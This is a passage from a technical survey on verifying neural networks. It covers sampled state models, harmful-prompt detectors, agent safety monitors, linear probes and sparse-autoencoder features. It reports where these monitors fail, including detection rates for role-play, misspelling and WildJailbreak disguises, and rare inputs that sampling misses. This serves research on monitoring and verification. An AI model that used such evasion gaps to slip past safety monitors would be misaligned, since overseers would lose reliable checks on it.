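The engineer used the three runs only to guess what to prove. If the engineer had guessed a limit of 0.9, the verifier would have found the counterexample (0, 1), which leaves A off and gives an output of 1. A pattern also makes verification easier, because a ReLU known to be on or off is a linear function.

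Such a specification can cover a much larger and less regular region than a small box around one image. But as with boxes in embedding space, many inputs that produce the pattern may be meaningless, and some real 7s may not produce it. Software can check whether each new input produces the pattern, just as it can check whether an input lies in a box.

### Provable explanations and graded verdicts

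Later work has used the same method to answer other questions about a classifier. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) look for a set of pixels that, if held constant, guarantees the classifier's answer under any permitted change to the other pixels. Their program starts with all the pixels in the set and tries to remove them one at a time. For each pixel, a verifier uses a network merged by Ladner and Althoff's method to check whether the answer could then change.

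If the small network passes the check, the program can remove the pixel from the set. If it fails with a real counterexample, the program keeps the pixel. If the counterexample is spurious, the program splits some neurons and repeats the check. The final set is minimal because removing any one of its pixels would break the guarantee, although a smaller set with different pixels may exist.

Merging cut the average time per image by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on a set of German traffic signs. The traffic signs still took an average of 10,235 seconds each, or nearly three hours. Anchors, a popular method that tests random changes and gives no proof, took about a second or less. But a verifier showed that its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. In most cases, random sampling had missed changes that altered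 the answer.

A verifier can also check a weaker claim when the original one is not proved. Marzari and colleagues arrange the possible outputs in a hierarchy, so that mistaking a cat for a dog might be tolerable while mistaking it for a car is not. A network that keeps within a tolerable group gets the verdict "abstract safe". They tested 50 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 100 seconds each. At the larger of two perturbation sizes, the original claim was proved for 27 images, failed for 11 and timed out for 12. When the classifier only had to keep animals apart from vehicles, 18 of the remaining 23 images passed, one failed and four timed out.

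The weaker claim was often easier to settle, but Marzari and colleagues prove that the graded problem is still NP-complete, so some cases may remain very slow. The hierarchy is part of the safety claim, so the analyst should choose it before seeing which mistakes the network makes.

### The size of network these proofs can handle

Merging is still an addition to verifiers' main method, which is to split the problem into smaller parts. Ladner and Althoff note that the top-ranked tools in a recent verification competition all use splitting, and the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, still does. The two approaches can work together, because a network merged for one set of inputs remains valid for every part of that set.

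The networks in these experiments range from 300 hidden neurons in ACAS Xu to 6,000 in the largest DeepAbstract classifier. GPT-2-small, which is tiny by current standards, has 36,864 neurons in its MLPs. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues described verification as improving quickly but still limited for state-of-the-art models.

Language models are difficult for reasons besides their size. Sorting neurons by whether they push an output up or down requires an activation function that never decreases, and GPT-2's GELU falls slightly before it rises. Ladner and Althoff's intervals can handle GELU, but attention poses another problem. It multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input, so the same neuron can push an output up for one text and down for another.

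Most of the proofs also cover a single run on a fixed-size input, and show that a classifier's answer stays the same when a given input changes slightly. A few cover a wider region of inputs, such as the ACAS Xu property about distant aircraft. Open-ended text has no single correct label to preserve, and each token the model generates becomes part of its next input. In 2022, Liu and colleagues listed even recurrent networks as an open problem for this kind of merging. To reuse one merged transformer at every token, as with the hovering drone, an engineer would first need a set of key-value caches that the model's cache never leaves.

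## State models built from recorded activations

An engineer without such a set of caches can still record part of a model's state on a few hundred texts and build a map from the recordings. The result is a *sampled abstraction*, in which every state and arrow comes from recorded runs. Sampled abstractions are quick to build, and some are good at detecting harmful requests or failing agents, but they are not enough to prove that a network is safe.

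### The usual recipe

Most of these maps come from the same five steps:

1. Run the network on a set of texts and save a hidden vector at every token.
2. Shrink each vector to a few numbers, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most.
3. Cluster the shrunken vectors. Each cluster becomes a state.
4. Count the moves between clusters and turn the counts into probabilities. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state.
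5. Score each cluster as safe or harmful, using the labels of the texts that landed in it.

Researchers first used this method on recurrent networks. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied it to large language models to detect hallucinations, adversarial attacks and text in an unusual style. Across the 180 settings tested, the highest AUROC for detecting attacks was 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

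*LUNA* summarises everything in the activations and can need from hundreds to millions of states. *ReGA* needs only 32 because it keeps only the directions related to safety.

### How ReGA scores a prompt

*ReGA* starts from 256 harmless requests, such as "What are the three primary colors?", and 64 harmful ones. Each request appears once alone and once with an answer, for a total of 640 texts. The method reads a vector from the model's middle layer, because early layers hold only low-level features and late layers may already reflect a decision to refuse. PCA reduces each vector from 4,096 numbers to 8, and k-means groups the reduced vectors into 32 clusters.

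Each cluster's score is the share of safe texts among the training texts that end in it. The score of a move between clusters is its probability in the Markov chain, which counts only moves from safe texts, so a move that is rare in safe texts scores close to 0. The method adds the scores of a prompt's last three clusters and the two moves between them, and the system refuses the prompt if the total is below a threshold.

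A worked example uses the last five clusters instead of three. The prompt asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. The model's state stays in a cluster with a score of 0.92 for three tokens, then moves to a cluster with a score of 0.12, a transition with probability 0.01, and remains there. The total is 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34, so the system refuses.

On six open models with about 7 billion parameters each, the average AUROC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for prompts with answers. Scoring a prompt takes about a hundredth of a second.

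### Maps of what an agent does

The same method works without access to activations if the states describe an agent's visible behaviour. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes each moment by a short list of true-or-false facts chosen by an expert. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The probabilities come from recorded runs. During use, a model checker computes the chance that the robot will stay safe given its current state, and the monitor intervenes if that chance is too low.

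Without the monitor, a simulated household agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of runs and completed 59.38% of its tasks. Stopping the agent at the strictest setting cut unsafe runs to 2.60%, but it completed only 10.42% of tasks. Warning the agent and letting it replan cut unsafe runs to 14.07%, and it completed 47.74% of tasks.

In simulated driving, the monitor gave some warning before every violation tested. The longest warning was 38.66 seconds, at a setting where it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the setting with no false alarms, warnings ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds.

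*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses even fewer states, with five levels of risk from "safe" to "violated". From 285 recorded runs, it estimates that an agent at the second level has a 13% chance of moving to "violated" at the next step.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) takes an agent's last action as its state, so a coding agent might move from "search" to "edit" to "execute". Across twelve datasets, the resulting maps have 7 to 43 states. They can replay at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs, and they reject nearly every run whose steps have been shuffled.

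Features computed from these maps, such as how often a run visits each state, predict failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94. But whether a run fits the map predicts failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Failing runs mostly follow the same transitions as successful ones, so an engineer could not prevent failures by forbidding transitions that are missing from the map.

### Missing arrows

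A state model built from recorded activations contains only the transitions that were recorded, and some methods then delete a few of those. Ginn and colleagues keep the most common transition for each cluster and input symbol, and discard a conflicting one if it is rare enough. Cho and colleagues drop any transition that occurred exactly once, unless it is the only way out of a state. Both choices simplify the state model and probably make it more accurate on typical inputs, but they are wrong for a safety proof because a dangerous transition may well be rare.

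*ReGA* leaves out even more, because it excludes every move the network made on harmful texts. This makes sense for a detector, which can treat a missing move as a reason for suspicion. But a zero in the chain means only that no safe training text made that move.

In the one-unit network, sampling can easily miss an arrow. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 random strings of 20 tokens, where each token is 2 with probability 0.001 and otherwise equally likely to be 0 or 1. The important arrow leads out of the region from 0 up to 0.5, which h cannot leave on tokens 0 and 1 alone.

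When h is below 0.5, token 0 sets it to 0.2, and token 1 either sets it to 0.1 or lowers it. Only token 2 can raise h past 0.5, and it takes at least three 2s close together. In a string with exactly three 2s, h passes 0.5 only if the 2s are consecutive and come after another token, or if the string contains 0, 2, 2, then one or two 1s, then another 2. Strings with four or more 2s are too rare to matter. Adding up the positions where these patterns can start gives a probability of about 2.3 in 100 million that a given string takes h past 0.5.

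The chance that at least one of the 1,000 strings crosses 0.5 is therefore about 1 in 44,000. The engineer would need about 130 million strings for a 95% chance of seeing the arrow at least once. Token 2 would still appear about 20 times in the 1,000 strings, so a reviewer who checked that every token had been tried would find nothing wrong.

A user can make h cross 0.5 by typing the tokens 0, 2, 2, 2. Typing 1, 1 next takes h to 0.98.

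Wang and Wei partly address this by adding 1 to the count of every transition that the experts haven't ruled out, so unseen transitions get a small probability instead of zero. If the experts are right and the model includes every possible state, it also includes every possible transition. However, the algorithm collects its states from the recorded runs, so a situation that never occurred in them has no state. Wang and Wei also had to drop the added counts for driving, because the method's statistical guarantee would have needed far too many runs. Their driving model therefore treats unseen transitions as impossible.

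### Mixed clusters

Even a state model that includes every possible transition is no use for a proof if its clusters mix safe and unsafe internal states. The scores in *ReGA* show that its clusters are mixed. In the cluster that scored 0.92, 8% of the training texts were harmful, and in the one that scored 0.12, 12% were safe. A sound analysis would have to treat both clusters as unsafe, and would then raise an alarm on most ordinary prompts.

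Some clusters carry almost no information about safety. Since 80% of the training texts are safe, a cluster unrelated to safety would score about 0.80, and one cluster in the published examples scores exactly 0.80.

The labels also describe the text, not the model's response to it. When a model refuses a harmful request, its state is still labeled harmful, even though the model behaved well. Even perfectly separated clusters would therefore support a claim about which requests the model receives, but a claim about its answers would need different labels.

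Gamma of one of these clusters is also very large. Clustering uses only 8 of the 4,096 directions, so the cell contains every vector with roughly the right values in those 8, whatever its values in the other 4,088. A verifier computing the arrows from such a cell would have to account for all of these vectors, and would probably find an arrow to nearly every other cell.

### A label that leaves out part of the state

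In a Markov chain, the probability of each next label depends only on the current label. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the condition for this, called *lumpability*, which Kemeny and Snell introduced in 1960. Any two concrete states with the same label must have the same probabilities of moving to each next label. The paper adds that a suitable grouping always exists if the number of labels can grow, but k-means doesn't search for one.

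One reason to doubt the condition in a transformer is that the label usually leaves out most of the key-value cache. Suppose two conversations reach the same cluster at the word "it", but "it" refers to a bomb in only one of them. Later layers and later tokens can still access that information in the cache, so the two conversations may soon go to different clusters.

X tested how well clustering recovers a known chain, using small transformers trained on sequences from a process with four hidden states. The visible symbols give a lot of information about the hidden state in an easy version of the test and very little in a hard version. All the transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as mathematically possible.

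The error in the recovered transition probabilities, measured by KL divergence (which is 0 for a perfect match), was:

| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the hard version, the clusters were no better than shuffled labels, although the network was close to optimal. In the easy version, the clusters worked, but those from an untrained network worked about as well. Those clusters mostly reflect which symbols the network has just read and are little evidence of what it learned.

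X also checked whether the previous two labels predict the next one better than the last label alone. They did, slightly, in the easy and medium versions, so the labels leave out some relevant history even where the map looks good. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends tests of this kind for chains built from agents' runs, along with an analysis of the uncertainty in the fitted probabilities.

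Such tests can expose a bad map, but passing them is weaker evidence that a map is good. They measure average prediction error, and a history that matters in one run out of a million barely changes that average.

### Ranking and coverage

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks harmful inputs above safe ones in a test set, so even a score of 0.975 does not guarantee that the detector will catch a given harmful input. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful prompts, and the detector scores 999 of them as more suspicious than every safe prompt and the last one as less suspicious than every safe prompt. The AUROC is still 0.999. Any threshold that lets safe prompts through will also let that harmful prompt through, and a user who finds it can send it repeatedly.

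The results of *ReGA* on other data show how much depends on the test set. With the threshold that was most accurate on the training texts, the method caught these shares of harmful inputs:

| Harmful inputs | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Four other collections of plain harmful texts | 87% |
| Requests disguised by role-playing | 48% |
| Requests in technical terms | 40% |
| Requests with misspellings | 40% |
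| WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate disguises | 14% |

The detector caught 35% of disguised requests, averaged over the four kinds of disguise. It may still be worth running because it adds almost no overhead, but it can't support a claim that covers every prompt.

### What sampling does certify

Random sampling can support a claim about how often a network fails. If the network fails on a fraction p of strings, the chance that n strings drawn independently at random all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if all n strings pass, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

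For the 1,000 strings above, the limit is 0.3%, which is very cautious because the actual failure rate is far lower. But the limit applies only to strings drawn with the same probabilities, so it is irrelevant to a user who types 0, 2, 2, 2. Even where the distribution matches, 0.3% may be too high. A service with a million conversations a day could have 3,000 failures a day and still be consistent with the test result.

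The strings have to be independent, so 1,000 strings of 20 tokens count as 1,000 samples, not 20,000. They also have to be fresh, so if the engineers fix a failure and rerun the same strings, the second result doesn't support the same conclusion.

The engineer can do all of this without a state model, by running the network and looking at the results. The same calculation can also be used to check a state model for missing transitions. If 1,000 fresh strings from a distribution use no transition that the state model lacks, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of strings from that distribution use one. This is a better test than checking whether the state model has stopped changing.

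Cho and colleagues prove a related result for a whole map. If the complete map has r transitions and each appears in at least a fraction p of runs, then

N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p

independent runs are enough to see all of them with probability 1 − δ. With one transition and δ = 0.05, this is the 3/n rule again. For a coding agent with 51 transitions that each appear in at least 1% of runs, it gives 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in one run out of 10,000, it gives about 69,300.

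Both r and p are hard to determine because they depend on transitions that may not have been seen yet. An engineer who has recorded 51 transitions can't tell from the recordings whether there is a 52nd. The formula also bounds only the chance of never seeing a transition, so it doesn't cover one that was seen once and then dropped from the map.

Wang and Wei's guarantee would put the estimated probability of staying safe within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. For the household agent, this would take between 530 and 100,000 runs per model. They used 30, and say they were testing whether the monitor is useful, not certifying it. By the 3/n rule, 30 runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 10%. They also point out that no number of runs would correct for states that leave out relevant history.

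### Extracting an automaton with guarantees

Following a network's own transitions sometimes produces a complete state model. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method for recurrent networks that treats each distinct hidden vector as a state. It begins with the starting vector, applies every input symbol to each vector on the list, and adds any new vectors that result. If no new vectors remain to be added, the list contains every state the network can reach.

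For the one-unit network with tokens 0 and 1, the complete list of reachable states contains only 0, 0.1 and 0.2. This proves that no other state is reachable with those tokens, because the method applies every token to every state instead of sampling strings. If token 2 is also allowed, the list never ends, because repeating token 2 gives 0.14, 0.28, 0.42 and so on.

Larger networks seldom return to exactly the same vector, so someone has to decide when two vectors are close enough to merge. That brings the problem back, because close vectors can separate later. Near 0.5, for example, each token 1 doubles the distance between two values of h.

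Agarwal and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to do this for transformers, turning a one-layer transformer into a *weighted automaton*, in which every transition has a numerical weight. To compute its output for a string, the automaton multiplies the weights along each path for that string and adds the products. Algorithms for analysing these automata already exist, so a faithful conversion would be valuable.

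The first part of the argument rewrites attention as a recurrent network. Each token i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the latest token also has a query q. Attention returns an average of the values:

output = Σ vᵢ·exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

A recurrent network can compute this by reading the tokens in order and keeping two running quantities, the logarithm of the total weight so far and the weighted average of the values so far. (As printed, the construction then divides by the total weight a second time. With two equally weighted values, 1 and 0, this gives 0.25 instead of 0.5. Leaving out the last division corrects it.)

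But both running quantities depend on q, which comes from the last token. The recurrent network therefore needs the last token before it reads the first one, and it has to start again with a new query when another token arrives. It can't continue from the old quantities because two texts can have the same quantities for one query and different ones for another. Suppose the first text has a token with key 1 and value 1 and another with key −1 and value 0, and the second text has the same keys with the values swapped. For a query of 0, both texts have a total weight of 2 and an average of 0.5. For a query of 1, the averages are about 0.88 and 0.12. The quantities for the query 0 are therefore not enough to tell the texts apart, although the next token may make them behave very differently.

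The construction is therefore correct for one position in the text, but it doesn't provide a single state that carries forward from token to token. A one-layer model without position information could have such a state if it kept a separate pair of running quantities for every token in the vocabulary, which would be about 39 million numbers with the vocabulary and vector width of GPT-2-small. This fails in deeper models because, from the second layer on, the query depends on all the earlier text and can take far too many values to list.

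This gap matters less because the second part of the argument uses only the network's outputs. It relies on *spectral learning*, which starts with a large table, called a Hankel matrix, that has a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output on the beginning followed by the ending. If all the rows are combinations of a few basic rows, a small automaton can reproduce the table exactly. Otherwise, singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, can be used to find a small automaton that approximates it.

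If the beginnings and endings have up to θ tokens each, the guarantee covers strings of up to θ tokens, but filling in the table requires running the network on every string of up to 2θ tokens. For the one-unit network with θ = 5, that is every string of up to ten tokens, including 0, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1. An engineer who can run the network on all these strings could check each one for safety directly. With GPT-2-small's vocabulary, even θ = 1 requires about 2.5 billion entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with θ, and they have not tried the method on real transformers.

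The third part is a statistical test that samples strings from a model and decides whether their distribution is close to that of a known automaton. The distance is the sum of the differences in probability over all strings, and the test accepts if this sum is below a tolerance ε.

The test can miss rare failures. If the model produces unsafe strings with total probability m, and the automaton differs only by assigning that probability to safe strings, the distance between them is only 2m. With ε = 0.01, the test can therefore accept an automaton that never produces unsafe strings when the model produces nearly 5,000 in every million. An accepted automaton can be even further away, at a distance of nearly 5ε/3, because the procedure that compares the shorter strings only separates distances below ε/3 from distances above ε. The number of samples needed also grows almost in proportion to the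 number of possible strings.

### Proving the arrows

A sampled map can become sound if a verifier computes its arrows by bounding the image of each cell. The clusters are then only guesses about where to draw the cells, so it doesn't matter that they came from a limited set of runs. In the one-unit network, this would add the arrow that 1,000 strings almost certainly missed.

Current verifiers are a long way from doing this for large language models, where the bounds would also have to allow for the cache.

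### Proofs that depend on a runtime check

It is often easier to prove that a network behaves well while its activations stay in some region, and to check during use that they do, than to prove it for every input. The region can come from recorded activations. If an input takes the activations outside it, the software stops or hands over to a backup, so the proof doesn't have to cover that case.

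In the one-unit network with all three tokens, the claim that h never reaches 0.9 is false. But from any h below 0.7, one more token always leaves h below 0.9, because token 0 gives 0.2, token 1 gives less than 0.9, and token 2 gives less than 0.84. Suppose a monitor checks h after every token and stops the network if h is 0.7 or more. On the string 0, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, it stops the network at 0.74, one token before the failure. The claim is then true of the network and monitor together, for strings of any length.

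In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used this approach on an Audi network that turns a camera image into the next point for a car to drive to. Verifying the whole network from the pixels up was infeasible, so they recorded the activations of a late layer on images from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, and noted the smallest and largest value of each neuron. A verifier then only had to analyse the remaining layers for all activations within those ranges.

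The ranges alone were often too loose, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. With these differences, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in that case, and they suspected that the network itself was at fault.

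No formula defines "the road bends right", so a small classifier was trained to recognise it from the same late layer. The proof doesn't cover images that this classifier misses, and the runtime check doesn't catch them. For some properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier was hardly better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded that information.

Checks of this kind can raise many false warnings. With 10,000 recorded images, a new image from the same source has a chance of about 2 in 10,000 of falling outside the range of any given neuron. With 768 neurons, up to about 15% of new images could trigger a warning. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes monitors that reduce warnings by tolerating violations by one or two neurons. But the proof assumes that every neuron is in range, so it doesn't cover inputs that these monitors accept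 despite a violation. Widening the ranges and then proving the property again would be safer. Sampling is the right way to estimate how often warnings will occur, because their frequency depends on typical use.

The verifier can also run while the system is in use. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) starts with a safety certificate, a function that proves a controlled system safe wherever the function satisfies certain inequalities. A monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach in the near future and checks the inequalities there, instead of verifying the certificate everywhere in advance.

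Some assumptions cannot be checked directly, for example that a camera image shows ordinary weather. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses monitors to estimate the probability that each such assumption holds, and then combines the estimates. If a proof needs two assumptions and each holds with probability 95%, both hold with probability at least 90%. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the estimates are.

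In a language model, the region has to limit the whole cache. The check would take little compute, since a cached vector doesn't change once the model has stored it. For GPT-2-small, the monitor would compare 18,432 new numbers with their allowed ranges at each token. The proof is harder because it has to hold for every combination of cached vectors within those ranges.

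## Probes and sparse features as abstract states

A probe is a simpler monitor than a list of allowed ranges because it compares one number with a threshold. An engineer who runs a probe on a language model may want to claim that the probe fires whenever the model does harm.

### A probe as two half-spaces

A linear probe divides all possible activation vectors into two half-spaces, so it is an abstraction with two cells, "firing" and "silent".

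The engineer's claim is true if the firing cell contains every state that the network can reach on an input in scope and from which harm can follow. As with the arrows between cells, "can follow" has to allow for every possible cache and next token. If the probe runs at every token and the software stops the model when the probe fires, it is enough for a harmful run to enter the firing cell once before the harm occurs.

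A *miss* is a harmful state in the silent cell. One reachable miss makes the claim false, however rarely it occurs. A *false alarm* is a harmless state in the firing cell. False alarms leave the claim true, but they block harmless requests. (States so close to the boundary that rounding could change the verdict have to count as silent.)

Lowering the threshold enlarges the firing cell, which can remove misses but adds false alarms. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three language models to flag toxic text. Each one ends in a linear probe, followed by a function that squeezes the probe's weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. They tested the classifiers on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts:

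| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 14 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0 | 3 |

The lower thresholds are just low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts, but they could still miss others. Even a new toxic text from the same source has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all of the first 100. In a larger set, each classifier gave some known toxic texts scores of 0.07 or less, well under every threshold in the table.

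### Why the half-space needs a limit

Suppose an activation vector has only two numbers, x1 and x2. A probe fires when x1 is above 1, and the later layers cause harm when x1 + x2/10 is 2 or more. The state (1.2, 0) is a false alarm. The state (0, 20) is a miss, and so are infinitely many others, because the abstract state "probe does not fire" allows any value of x2.

If x2 never exceeds 5, then x1 + x2/10 is at most 1.5 in the silent cell, and the probe has no misses. Whether the probe is sound therefore depends on how far the activations can go in a direction it ignores. A linear probe on a GPT-2-small vector ignores 767 directions. If the vector moves far enough along one of them, the later layers may produce almost any output, so a proof has to start from a bounded region that contains every reachable state.

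The network's design provides one such bound. Before each block, GPT-2 rescales the vector to a length of at most about 27.7, then applies fixed weights. A probe that reads the vector right after this step therefore has a bound that holds for every input, though most vectors within that bound probably correspond to no text. Recorded activations, together with a runtime check, can provide a tighter region.

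The engineer then has to prove that no silent state in the region leads to harm, which means analysing all the later layers. Kezins and colleagues avoided this by working from the harmful side. They took a region around the vectors of known toxic texts and checked whether all of it lies in the firing cell. If the region is a box, the lowest weighted sum in it is

b + Σ min(wᵢ·lᵢ, wᵢ·uᵢ)

where b is a constant, wᵢ is the weight on the i-th number, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values of that number in the box. The formula takes the worse end of each range, so the check is exact and almost instant.

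Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0, and the probe fires above 0. Two toxic texts give the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 3), with sums of 2 and 1, so the probe fires on both. The smallest box around them also contains (1, 3), where the sum is −1. The check fails, even though perhaps no text produces that vector.

Kezins and colleagues built their boxes from 10,000 toxic texts, first with one box per classifier and then with several smaller ones. Every configuration contained a miss at every threshold they tried. Empty corners caused some of the misses, but some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes also scored below the thresholds. For Llama, even a successful proof would have covered little, because its single box contained only 23% of new toxic texts.

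They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic vectors. At the higher thresholds, the firing cell contained 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The Llama figure is hard to believe because its threshold is the lowest score among 100 toxic test texts, and it would be almost impossible for a fifth of similar texts to score lower. The fitted distribution probably describes the real vectors poorly.

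All these checks concern the classifier's last step and one kind of harm. A harmful text unlike the 10,000 may produce a vector outside every box.

### What a list of features leaves out

In a sparse autoencoder with ReLU units, each feature is on when a weighted sum is positive, so each feature works like a probe. A widely used autoencoder for GPT-2-small has 24,576 of them. A list of its active features records which side of 24,576 boundaries the vector lies on, and the cell is the overlap of that many half-spaces. This is far finer than a single probe or the 32 clusters of *ReGA*. (TopK autoencoders keep only the k strongest features, so their cells also depend on how the features rank.)

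On average, about 74 features are active in this autoencoder. Even if an engineer records their exact strengths, the vector can move in at least 768 − 74 = 694 directions without changing any of them. As long as no other feature switches on, the autoencoder returns the same output while the model continues from a different vector. A proof has to allow for the difference between the true vector and the autoencoder's output, called the *reconstruction error*, which no feature describes.

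### Features under rewording

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined both the stability of the features and the size of the error in *replacement networks*, a term that covers sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a few active features at a time, but it approximates an MLP's output instead of reproducing its own input.

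The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, picked one word with many meanings from each, and reworded the text before it in three ways. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym, a medium change replaced every content word, and a major change was a full rephrasing by a language model. For each sentence and layer, they recorded the vectors that the rewordings produced at the chosen word and drew the smallest box around them. They then searched the box for the vector whose 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original vector.

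They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. It is 1 for identical lists. The table gives the overlap at each model's worst layer:

| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
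| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For two lists of 20, an overlap of 0.27 means that they share eight or nine features, and 0.05 means that they share two.

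These figures describe the worst vector that the search found in each box, which may not correspond to any actual sentence. This limit also applies to the paper's main example, a request that begins "Describe how someone could culture a sample". In Gemma 2 2B, four of the request's eight strongest features concern biology, such as mold growth. One of the rewordings used to build the box changes "someone" to "somebody". The search found a vector in the box for which none of the four biology features is among the top eight, but this does not show that the sentence with "somebody" loses them.

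Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested real rewordings in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* by having a language model replace one word in each text with a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the strongest features stayed the same, depending on the model and autoencoder, with 71% to 73% for Gemma 2 2B. Ladner and Althoff's 0.62 for that model means that about 77% of the 20 features stayed the same. Their search may therefore not change the features much more than an ordinary synonym does, though the two studies chose layers and features differently.

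Li and colleagues also followed a few of the strongest features in each text, and no synonym switched any of them off, so the lost features must be among the weaker ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain why this happens in TopK autoencoders in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. A feature just above the cutoff is switched off if a rewording moves a few other features past it. In one case, a paraphrase moved a feature from 128th place, the last above the cutoff, to 155th. Features nearest the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

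Rare features were the least stable under paraphrase. When the autoencoder kept 32 features per vector, a rare feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase 65% of the time. With 128 features, this fell to 50%, although the reconstruction error also fell. So an engineer who picks the autoencoder with the smallest error may get less reliable labels. This matters for safety because a feature for something like growing pathogens would probably be rare.

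Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty that applied whenever a feature just below the cutoff came close to overtaking one that should stay above it. On new GPT-2 texts, this raised the rate for rare features from 47% to 56% with almost no loss in reconstruction. It helped slightly on a Qwen model and not at all on Gemma 2 9B.

Some features look stable on average. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports that the features selected for five personality traits, one per trait, all still passed the selection test after all 500 pairs of texts per trait were paraphrased. The feature for extraversion was active on 446 of the texts that showed the trait, but the one for agreeableness was active on only 224. A feature can therefore pass a test of averages and still be inactive on more than half of the texts it should mark. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)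 reports that adding context or a wrapper to a prompt changed the active features more than small local edits did.

### Bounding the gap between a model and its replacement

Stable features are not enough for a safety claim. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a replacement network that always activates the same harmless features. Its overlap is 1 for every rewording, but its features are unrelated to the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require the replacement to match the part of the model it replaces.

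They call a replacement *δ-equivalent* on a set of states if, for every state in the set, each number in its output is within δ of the model's corresponding number. An autoencoder's output is compared with the original vector, and a transcoder's with the output of the MLP. The faithfulness gap is the smallest δ for which the replacement is δ-equivalent on the set.

Ladner and Althoff bound the gap by joining the two parts into one *difference network*, which runs both on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. Suppose part of a model returns x, its replacement returns 0.9x, and x lies between 0 and 10. Bounding the two outputs separately gives 0 to 10 and 0 to 9, which only shows that the difference lies between −9 and 10. The difference network returns 0.1x, which lies between 0 and 1. Zonotopes suit this calculation because they can represent both outputs in terms of the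 same x.

The verifier tries different values of δ and keeps the smallest it can prove, which gives an upper bound on the gap. An attack searches the same box for the vector with the largest difference, which gives a lower bound. The true gap lies between them. For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff folded the autoencoder's wide layer into a single small matrix, which reduced the computation for that part by a factor of 32. A typical check took 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

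At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier proved that the autoencoder's gap on a typical sentence was below 1, which is about how much rewording a sentence changes the model's own vectors. The gap grew in later layers for every model tested. A rising upper bound alone could result from the verifier's imprecision, but the lower bound rose too, so the replacements are less faithful in later layers.

The bounds are looser for TopK autoencoders because the verifier often cannot determine which features stay in the top k. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 for minor rewordings. For major rewordings, they were 0.187 and 1.935, and almost all of the 131,072 features were undecided.

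### What retraining achieved

Ladner and Althoff next retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 with verification-aware training. The loss includes the size of the set that the verifier computes for the difference, so training shrinks the quantity that the proof must bound. The certified gap fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14.

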